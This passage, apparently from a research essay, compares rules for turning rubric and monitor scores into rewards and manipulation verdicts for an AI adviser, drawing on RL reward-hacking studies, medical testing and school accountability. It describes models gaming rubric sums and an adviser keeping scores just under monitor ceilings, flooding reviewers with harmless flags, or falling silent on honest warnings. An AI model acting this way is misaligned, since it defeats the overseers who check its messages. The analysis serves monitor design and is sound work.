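| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The score change from the paraphrase indicates how much of any change might be noise. Under the sum, deleting the most important advice lowered the score by less than a harmless rewording raised it. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops the key advice and names one more item scores 6.4 points higher than the original. Under ProRubric the same swap leaves the score unchanged, which is an improvement but still protects the key advice only weakly.

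A company could run a similar test on its adviser's reward before training. It could take honest messages, remove the main risk or tick the preferred option in advance, and check whether the reward drops. If the reward doesn't drop, training probably won't discourage those changes.

### Other explanations for the fall

Shortening the answers barely improved appropriateness, although length seemed the likely cause because the trained answers were almost four times as long. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness only rose from 26.0 to 27.1. Changing the weights didn't help either. Appropriateness was 25.3 when the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave none to duplicates or formatting.

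Scores fell with every judge, but the size of the loss varied. The main scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which showed a loss of 28.1 points. With GPT-5.6-luna, from another company, the untrained model scored 33.7, the model trained on the sum 14.4 and ProRubric 20.3. A judge from the same family as the one used in training showed a loss of only 8.2 points. A company that checks its adviser with such a judge could therefore miss most of the loss.

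The researchers also tried a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its untrained behaviour. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that the penalty restored appropriateness only once it had stopped the model from learning. This is roughly true of the sum, where a penalty of 0.01 left appropriateness at 27.9 and a penalty of 0.04 raised it to 49.3, but coverage was then only 28.4.

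With ProRubric, though, a penalty of 0.01 gave 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. That keeps most of the original appropriateness and about half of the gain in coverage, which looks like a better compromise than ProRubric alone. At a penalty of 0.04, ProRubric led the sum by 4.3 points, less than the 5 the researchers had required in advance.

The training material did not cause the problem. Another model learned by imitating example answers that came with the medical rubrics, each the best of six by rubric score. It reached 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Choosing the best of six therefore did no visible harm, whereas hundreds of steps of training on a similar score did, though the example answers may simply have been well written. Imitation also lowered the larger model's score on a difficult science test by 12 points.

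### Trades that survive between the groups

Grouping prevents trades within a group but not between groups, because the reward still adds up the groups. For a training question from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric sorted the 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer that fails to recognize the emergency but passes the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 75% of the reward. Explaining possible causes counts twice as much as recognizing the emergency because its criteria have twice the total weight.

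A company that grouped covertness with harm would face the same problem. A good score on one could not offset a bad score on the other, but good scores on incentive and intent could still make up for failing the group.

Putting all the criteria into one group rules out such trades. When the researchers tried this, appropriateness was 36.9, almost the same as ProRubric's 36.8, and coverage was lower, at 33.5. One reason is that the reward became sparser. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, and in about two thirds of cases all eight received the same reward, which left nothing to learn from. An adviser whose early messages all breached at least one ceiling would have the same problem.

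This result also casts some doubt on the researchers' explanation for the remaining loss, that the model keeps adding material because the group scores are still added together. With only one group there is nothing to add together, yet the answers still averaged 9,600 characters. The sparse reward may have hidden a benefit, but it seems at least as likely that the criteria did too little to discourage long answers.

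Training on a sum does not always do damage. In a test with four general criteria, training on their sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The medical rubrics rewarded models for merely mentioning things, while the science rubrics more often required a derivation. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them also helped much less than ProRubric did.

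### Vetoes compared with averages

A veto can penalize one failure more heavily than a group does, because it can cancel the entire reward. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) use vetoes in *CARE* to close loopholes that a model finds during training. At each step, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the model has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that acts as a veto. In one case, a user wanted a sports broadcast script, but the rubric asked only for "a script", and the model returned Python code. The judge then added a veto on programming scripts.

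With *R* as the share of criteria that the answer meets, the new reward is

*R*′ = *R* × ∏ *v*ⱼ,

where *v*ⱼ is 1 if the answer respects veto *j* and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria and breaks a veto on the tenth earns 0.9 under an average and nothing under this rule. The verdicts are yes or no, so there is no allowance for small breaches of the kind that ELECTRE permits.

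To isolate the effect of the veto, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same procedure for finding loopholes but averaged the new criteria in with the others. The table shows the results on three tests of how well models handle instructions and open-ended requests. Higher scores are better on all three, but the scales differ.

| Training method | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
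| Fixed rubric, averaged | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Loophole criteria, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Loophole criteria as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Vetoes, but no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

The vetoes beat averaging on all three. This is the most direct evidence here that a veto can work better than letting other criteria make up for a breach. The evidence is modest, because the comparison reports single figures without error ranges and the differences on InfoBench and FollowBench are small.

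In the last row, the vetoes were less reliable because the judge had no reference answers and had to recognize loopholes unaided. The model did worse than with the fixed rubric on two of the three tests. In a separate audit, human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions when it had a reference answer and 67.1% when it didn't. Li and colleagues point out that a veto amplifies the effect of a wrong criterion. This is a serious limitation for manipulation verdicts, because an overseer will seldom have a trusted reference message to compare with the adviser's.

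### A veto that gives no reward for compliance

An adviser that earns reward for a low covertness score has a reason to add disclosures whether or not they help anyone. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, found a way to avoid this kind of incentive in image generation. Their model, FLUX.2, had learned to please a model of human preferences in two undesirable ways. It inserted garbled text, and it made images look like photographs when users had asked for another style. They built detectors for both faults and used them as a *one-sided veto*:

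*P*′ = *P* − *v* × max(*P*, 0).

*P* is the preference reward, measured relative to the average image in the batch, and *v* is 1 if a detector finds a fault. A faulty image with a preference reward of 1.2 drops to 0, one with −0.5 stays at −0.5, and an image without the fault gets no extra reward. The veto removes only positive preference reward, so a faulty image can still be rewarded for containing the objects the user requested.

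Ban and colleagues compared the veto with adding the detectors' verdicts to the sum. With one preference model, images from the veto run beat the original model's in 63.5% of comparisons, and images from the sum run did so in 52.6%. With a second preference model, the figures were 57.1% for the veto and 41.9% for the sum.

Training with no detectors did slightly better than the veto, at 64.2% and 58.1%. The veto mostly avoided the damage caused by adding the verdicts to the sum, but didn't improve the images overall. It may have reduced the two faults it targeted, since clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, compared with 3% without detectors. Each result comes from a single training run.

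The veto also had to apply only where the behaviour was a fault. A photographic look is fine if the user asked for a photograph. When Ban and colleagues let the detectors fire regardless of the request, the win rate with the first preference model fell from 63.5% to 55.9%, although it hardly changed with the second. Similarly, urgency in the adviser's messages can be a pressure tactic, but it can also be appropriate, such as when a backup has failed.

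*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that also takes partly met criteria into account. Its rubrics for questions about images separate essential criteria from additional ones. An answer gets zero reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. The additional criteria count only if the answer passes this gate.

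The second condition would help against message B, which stays just under every ceiling. A company could allow a message with one score close to its ceiling but flag a message with two or more. This would act much like a cap on the total, without requiring a common scale.

The method raised the average score across 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with training that rewarded only checkable final answers. The criteria, the scoring and the gate all changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

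### Failures that nobody named

These rules can't penalize a failure that nobody has named, just as they can't penalize influence that no axis measures. In the medical experiment, the sum didn't penalize a needless high-risk test because no criterion forbade it. Grouping the same criteria barely changed this, but the failure clauses did penalize it. Ban and colleagues wrote their detectors only after examining 205 failures of an earlier model.

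Researchers disagree about whether the main problem is missing criteria or the sum itself. Mahmoud and colleagues earlier found that rubric scores rose while judges without a rubric preferred the original model. They attributed this to rubrics that leave out important failures, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem mainly to the sum.

The paper's results support both explanations. Adding one criterion, that the answer stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness under the plain sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did without any new criterion. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method, because it nearly duplicates what the physicians' criteria measure. It also carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. ProRubric with the extra criterion reached 43.1, higher than either change alone, so a company has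 reason to improve both its list of failures and the way it combines them.

### Keeping the sum but changing the criteria

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the sum in place and make it a moving target. At every training step they remove a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, always keeping at least three. If *m*ᵢ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, the reward is

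*R* = Σ *m*ᵢ*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *m*ᵢ*w*ᵢ.

All answers to a question are scored on the same subset of criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. Removing criteria is meant to stop the model from relying on any single trick to earn reward at every step, but this works less well when some criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same trick and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, which raises that chance to 50%.

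Yang and colleagues measured quality with a stronger judge that was not used in training. With 50% dropout, their largest model (8 billion parameters) averaged 57.4 on science questions late in training, up from 50.4 without dropout, and 30.1 on medical questions, up from 28.2. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. We would expect some decline to remain, because dropout leaves the relative incentives unchanged on average, so easy criteria can still make up for a hard one.

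It is impossible to tell whether dropout works better than grouping because the tests and judges differed. A company could use both, but removing a veto at random would leave some breaches unpunished.

### Models judging models

Language models gave most of the scores in these experiments. When Yang and colleagues used the ordinary sum, the training judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model's medical answers rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% and then declined. In such cases the model seems to be learning what the weaker judge fails to detect.

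Stronger judges also have limits. On the physicians' own criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an agreement score of 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65. On criteria about complex responses, it scored 0.45, against 0.57 for the average physician. When judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained medical model to ProRubric in 33% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%. The claim that ProRubric gives better medical answers than the untrained model therefore depends on which judge is right.

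Yu and colleagues tested their judge on answers designed to win undeserved credit, for example by using technical jargon to hide the lack of an answer. The judge wrongly gave credit on 18.0% of the criteria for these answers when ordinary software checked exact values such as numbers and times, and on 21.2% without the software. Covertness and intent have no exact values to check, so a judge of the adviser's messages couldn't rely on such software.

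## False alarms on legitimate persuasion

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and flag an honest message. Sometimes the score is wrong, as when a message that deserves 0.2 on covertness gets 0.65. But even an accurate score can cause a false alarm, which better measurement would not prevent. Message C, the honest warning, is meant to change the engineer's mind, so its intent score of 0.7 is correct but still exceeds the ceiling of 0.6.

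### How four small error rates add up

Suppose the adviser sends 1,000 messages, of which 990 are honest and 10 are manipulative, and each of the four axes wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. A single axis would flag about 50 honest messages. If the axes err independently, the any-breach rule has a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, and flags about 184. Even if it catches all ten manipulative messages, 95% of its flags are false alarms.

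The errors may not be independent, but there are limits on how much this matters. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, a paper on medical testing, gives the upper limit for two tests. If a positive result on either is enough, the false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the two separate rates. By the same reasoning, four axes can flag at most 20% of honest messages, which happens when no honest message trips more than one. The lowest possible figure is 5%, when all four axes make their mistakes on the same messages. If the errors are normally distributed, the cases in between look like this:

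| Correlation between each pair of axes | Honest messages flagged | Number out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% | 184 |
| 0.5 | 14.4% | 143 |
| 0.8 | 10.6% | 105 |
| 1 | 5.0% | 50 |

Some correlation between the scores is likely in practice, since a judge biased against a blunt tone might raise both the intent and harm scores. But even at a correlation of 0.8, the false-alarm rate is twice that of a single test.

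The all-elements rule almost never flags an honest message by accident. If each of the four axes has a 5% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, the chance is 0.05⁴, or about one in 160,000. Its more common error is missing manipulative messages. If a message deserves a flag on every axis and each flag is raised 90% of the time, the all-elements rule catches the message only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time, while the any-breach rule almost always catches it.

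Requiring at least two breaches would reduce false alarms from measurement error to 1.4%, but the rule would still miss the hidden nudge and flag the honest warning.

### Fewer false alarms mean more room under the ceiling

A company could keep the any-breach rule and make each ceiling more lenient. To flag only 5% of honest messages in total, each axis may flag a share *a*, where

1 − (1 − *a*)⁴ = 0.05, so *a* = 1 − 0.95^(1/4) = 0.0127.

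Each axis may therefore flag only 1.27% of honest messages. With normally distributed noise, a threshold that flags 5% is 1.64 standard deviations above the average honest score, and one that flags 1.27% is 2.23 above.

If honest messages average 0.3 on an axis, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ceiling moves from 0.46 to 0.52. This gives the adviser about 0.06 more room on every axis, which edge gaming exploits. A manipulative message whose true covertness score is 0.55 would breach the old ceiling 80% of the time, but the new one 60% of the time.

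Adding axes makes this worse. With eight axes, the threshold has to rise to 2.49 standard deviations. A designer who adds an axis to catch a new trick must either accept more false alarms or loosen the ceilings that catch the old tricks. The trade-off is milder when errors are correlated, but it disappears only if the axes always err together, and then the extra axes catch very little that one axis would miss.

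### Students who have to pass every exam

Education researchers have studied this problem for decades, because universities also have to combine several imperfect scores into one decision. Passing a student corresponds to "clear" and failing one to "flag", so failing a student who deserved to pass is a false alarm, and passing one who deserved to fail is a missed manipulation. Requiring students to pass every exam corresponds to the any-breach rule, and requiring only a sufficient average corresponds to the compensatory rule.

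*Testing in Higher Education* (Yocarini, 2019) describes a simulation based on the grades of about 800 first-year psychology students in Rotterdam. Each simulated student had a true ability in each of 8 or 12 courses, and each exam grade was that ability plus random error. The simulation covered 144 combinations of conditions, such as exam reliability and the number of retakes, with 500 sets of 2,000 students for each combination. The table shows the average results for four rules, using the Dutch scale from 1 to 10.

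| Rule | Wrongly failed (false alarm) | Wrongly passed (missed manipulation) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 5.5 | 2% | 62% | 6% |
| Same average, no grade below 4 | 14% | 41% | 17% |
| Same average, no grade below 5 | 26% | 29% | 26% |
| At least 5.5 in every exam | 31% | 21% | 24% |

The first column is the share of deserving students who failed, and the second is the share of undeserving students who passed. When students had to pass every exam, nearly a third of the deserving ones failed. When their scores were averaged, hardly any deserving students failed, but most undeserving students passed. The mixed rules, which resemble ceilings combined with a cap on the total, came in between.

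Under each rule, a student deserved to pass if the rule would have passed them on their true abilities. The 62% is therefore a share of the students whose true average was below 5.5, a fairly small group. The average rule made the fewest errors overall.

With a stricter requirement of 6.5, the every-exam rule made fewer errors overall than the average, 10% against 23%, but it still failed 42% of the students who deserved to pass. Its total was low only because very few students truly deserved at least 6.5 in every exam. If most of an adviser's messages are honest, most of the messages a company judges deserve to pass, so the low total error rate in that simulation is weak evidence that the rule would make few errors there.

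More exams led to more wrongful failures under the every-exam rule, as expected mathematically, and the rules differed less when the exams were highly correlated. The simulation assumes that students study the same way whatever the rule, so it can be used to study false alarms from noise but not gaming.

Real exams can have much lower false-alarm rates when nearly everyone is well prepared. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* estimates errors for students who took three tests. Each test alone failed at most 2% of the students who deserved to pass it. Requiring students to pass all three wrongly failed 3.5% of those who deserved to pass and passed 17% of those who did not.

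But only 2.3% of the students were undeserving, so false alarms still outnumbered correct flags. The rule failed 5.3% of all students, and by these figures nearly two thirds of those it failed should have passed. A company whose adviser rarely manipulates anyone would face the same problem even with quite accurate scores.

*Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems* (McBee, Peters and Waterman, 2014) compares "and", "or" and "mean" rules for choosing pupils for gifted programmes. If admission corresponds to "clear", the "and" rule is the any-breach rule, because one low score keeps a pupil out, and the "or" rule is the all-elements rule, because one good score is enough to get in. A deserving pupil with a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests gets in 73% of the time under "and" and 99.9% of the time under "or".

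McBee and colleagues also simulated the mixed system that the state of Georgia requires. According to Yocarini, they found that errors were more common when the tests were less reliable or less correlated, and that the system wrongly kept out more pupils than it wrongly let in. For manipulation verdicts, the equivalent is more false alarms than misses.

### Schools with more groups to satisfy

From 2000, California used a similar rule to award money to schools for growth in test scores. A school had to meet a growth target overall and in every sufficiently large subgroup, such as Latino, white or disadvantaged pupils. An award corresponds to "clear", a refusal to "flag", and each subgroup to an axis.

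Kane and Staiger (2002), in *Racial Subgroup Rules in School Accountability Systems*, say that requiring every subgroup to meet its target is like making each school flip a coin for every subgroup and rewarding only the schools that get heads every time. In elementary schools with white, African American and Latino subgroups, the white subgroup met its target in 83% of schools, the African American subgroup in 87% and the Latino subgroup in 90%, but all three met their targets in only 69%.

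The figure would have been 65% (0.83 × 0.87 × 0.90) if the results had been independent, and 83% if failures had overlapped as much as possible. The real figure is much closer to 65%, so a school's result for one subgroup was a weak predictor of its result for another.

Diverse schools won awards least often. Among the smallest fifth of schools, 82% of those with one subgroup won an award, compared with 47% of those with four or more. Yet scores had risen slightly more in the diverse schools, by an average of 36.0 points compared with 33.4. The gap in awards was smaller among the largest schools, at 88% compared with 69%, because the average scores of larger subgroups fluctuate less.

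Kane and Staiger estimate that between 50% and 80% of the variation in annual score changes came from small samples or one-off events, such as a dog barking outside during a test. Two advisers who behave identically could likewise get different results if a company scored one on four axes and the other on eight.

The subgroup targets don't seem to have helped the pupils they were meant to protect. Kane and Staiger compared schools where a minority group was just large enough to have its own target with schools where it was slightly too small. They found no sign of better minority scores where the group had a target, in either California or Texas. The comparison isn't perfect, since a school near the cutoff may not know which side it will be on next year. But it suggests that a separate standard can produce many false alarms without improving what it measures.

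### Honest influence that breaches a ceiling

This leaves open what to do about message C, whose scores are accurate. One answer is to accept the flag as correct. Carroll and colleagues describe a conservative proposal to class all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. The proposal is attractive because nobody has to decide which changes in a person's beliefs are bad for her.

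One objection is that almost any AI system that deals with people will influence them, and many such systems are useful only because they do. For example, a tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises earns reward by changing what pupils believe about maths, so it scores high on incentive. If it plans the lessons, it scores high on intent too. But a tutor that didn't try to change its pupils' beliefs would be useless. People can also consent to influence, for instance by asking a system to get them to learn more maths.

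This objection seems right, at least for verdicts. A ceiling on intent low enough to satisfy the conservative view would flag every recommendation the adviser writes, because the company uses it to make recommendations. The other three axes would then make no difference. Flagging the tutor is hard to defend unless it uses its influence for something the pupil never asked for, such as keeping her on the app after she has finished.

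Message C, the urgent warning, is a similar case. It breaches the ceilings on incentive and intent by doing what any good warning does. The flag isn't defensible as a finding of manipulation, but it is easier to defend as a reason for someone to check the log, because a manipulative adviser could invent an emergency. If the backup were working, the message would be deceptive, and its covertness score should be much higher.

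Graphic images of the dangers of smoking or of texting while driving are harder to judge. Carroll and colleagues mention that such images may tell viewers nothing new and don't work by rational argument, but don't seem clearly manipulative either. Such an image would exceed a ceiling on intent. It would probably stay under a ceiling on covertness, because viewers can see what it is for. The harm score depends on whether the company measures outcomes or process. Fewer people smoking is a good outcome, but an image that works through disgust arguably bypasses the viewer's reasoning.

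Carroll and colleagues discuss a broad definition of process harm that counts bypassed deliberation as harm. Its proponents concede that it might also wrongly condemn a story that plays on emotions. For the engineer, the equivalent might be a warning about cooling with a photograph of a burnt-out server room attached. Flagging the message is defensible if the photograph makes a fire seem much more likely than it is. If the risk is real and the message states its size, the photograph mainly makes the engineer take the risk seriously.

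A default option exceeds the ceiling on covertness, as message A does, and flagging is easiest to defend in this case. Even a default with good results, such as automatic registration for organ donation, may override people's own deliberation. But some default is unavoidable, since a form with nothing ticked also steers people, usually towards leaving things as they are. A default is defensible if the adviser tells the engineer which option is already selected and why, which message A hides. Flagging a default also does little harm, because the adviser can untick the box and resend the form.

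### What false alarms do to the adviser and the reviewer

If training penalizes every flag, false alarms can teach the adviser to keep quiet. Suppose an honest warning earns a reward of 1 if the rule clears it and −5 if the rule flags it, while saying nothing earns 0. With a false-alarm rate of *f*, the expected reward for sending the warning is

(1 − *f*) − 5*f* = 1 − 6*f*,

which is positive only if *f* is below 1/6, or 16.7%. At the single-test rate of 5%, the warning earns 0.70 on average, so the adviser should send it. At 18.5% it earns −0.11, so the adviser does better by staying silent. These rewards are invented, but some penalty will always be large enough to have this effect. Message C would do even worse than the average honest message, because its accurate scores already breach two ceilings.

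When the adviser stops sending warnings, the number of flags falls, and a company that tracks only flags will wrongly think that its adviser has become less manipulative. A better check is to create harmless faults in a test network and count how many the adviser reports.

The other worry is that reviewers will stop reading flagged messages carefully. With 184 false alarms and ten real cases, a reviewer who clears every flag without reading it is right 95% of the time. At ten minutes per message, reading all 194 carefully would take about 32 hours, compared with about ten hours for a single test that produced 60 flags. Few people would read the hundredth false alarm as carefully as the first, though how quickly their attention declines is an empirical question.

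False alarms can cancel the benefit of a stricter rule by leaving reviewers less time for each message. Suppose an AI sends ten manipulative messages, and a careful reviewer recognizes 80% of those she sees while a hurried one recognizes 40%. If the any-breach rule sends all ten to a hurried reviewer, she stops four on average. If a narrower test sends only seven to a careful reviewer, she stops between five and six. The overseer may also start to ignore the "manipulative" label if most of the messages that carry it turn out to be sound advice.

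### Scoring messages more than once

Averaging four independent scores per axis halves the random error. In the earlier example, the ceiling that flags 5% of honest messages in total then drops from 0.52 to 0.41, so the company gets fewer false alarms than before and leaves less room for manipulation. Borderline cases are worth a second look. In the study of the three tests, about 60–65% of the students who failed one test would have passed an equivalent repeat.

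Averaging the scores helps only if their errors are independent. A language model that misreads a blunt tone will probably misread it all four times. Averaging also won't change a correct score of 0.7.

Rescoring only the flagged messages would give a manipulative message several chances to pass, as resubmission does under a random ceiling. Similarly, retakes in Yocarini's simulation reduced wrongful failures but increased wrongful passes. The company should therefore score every message the same number of times and use the average.

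More precise scores also make edge gaming easier. Suppose every ceiling is 0.6, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the adviser accepts a 5% chance of a flag. It can then aim for a true score no higher than about 0.38 on every axis. With four scores per axis, it can aim for 0.49. If the company improves its measurements without lowering its ceilings, a manipulative adviser benefits as well as an honest one.

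### Referring messages to a person

A company can also refer each breach to a human reviewer, who decides whether it was manipulation. Doctors often combine tests in this way. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* describes an "and" sequence, in which doctors run the second test only if the first is positive, and treat the patient only if both are. Here the any-breach rule would be the first test and the reviewer's judgment the second.

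If the reviewer wrongly upholds 10% of the 184 false alarms, about 18 remain. If she recognizes 80% of the ten manipulative messages, eight remain flagged. She can also consider things that no ceiling covers, such as whether the backup has really failed, so referral is the only remedy here that deals with message C without changing the ceilings. Message B never reaches her, so to catch it the company would also have to send her a random sample of cleared messages.

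Referral gives the adviser a second person to influence. If message B's selective summary misleads the engineer, it may also mislead a reviewer who reads it. The reviewer should probably read the logs before the message. An adviser could also overload her with harmless messages that breach a ceiling, leaving her no time for the ones that matter. Penalizing the adviser for each referral would discourage this, but it would also bring back the penalty that made silence the best choice.

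### Partial penalties and exemptions

Kane and Staiger suggest making awards proportional, so that a school whose successful subgroups contain 75% of its pupils gets 75% of the money. This makes a single unlucky result much less damaging, but it works badly for manipulation verdicts. Message A, the hidden nudge, breaches one of the four ceilings and would lose a quarter of its reward, while message C, the honest warning, breaches two and would lose half. Proportional awards also let good scores offset a bad one, which a non-compensatory rule is meant to prevent.

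Exemptions deal more directly with honest messages that score high for good reasons. A company might exempt urgent warnings from the ceilings on incentive and intent, but an adviser then gains by making its messages look urgent. Some schools have exploited exemptions in much the same way. Deming (2016) notes studies in Texas and elsewhere which found that some schools raised their published scores by classifying weak pupils as eligible for special education or otherwise exempting them from the exam.

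The minimum size for a subgroup was also a kind of exemption, since smaller groups didn't count separately. In one comparison of Texas schools, 42% of schools with 9% Latino pupils earned the top rating, but less than 20% of schools with 10% did, because the group began to count at 10%. Kane and Staiger found some bunching of schools just below the minimum for African American pupils, which may mean that schools reclassified pupils or kept some away on test day. They found no bunching for Latino pupils in Texas and none in California, so schools don't always game an exemption when they can.

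An exemption is safer if it depends on a record the adviser can't write. For example, the company could exempt a warning only when a separate monitoring system has recorded the backup failure. Even then, the adviser might use a real fault to justify an exaggerated message, so the ceilings on covertness and harm should still apply.

Consent could justify an exemption for the tutor. Carroll and colleagues consider asking people in advance what influence they want, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. They warn that a platform's interests may conflict with what its users say they want, and that respecting some of those wishes may be unethical. Approval in advance is much stronger evidence than approval afterwards, because an adviser that has changed what the engineer wants may also have changed what she approves of. Advance approval is stronger still if someone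 other than the adviser asks for it.
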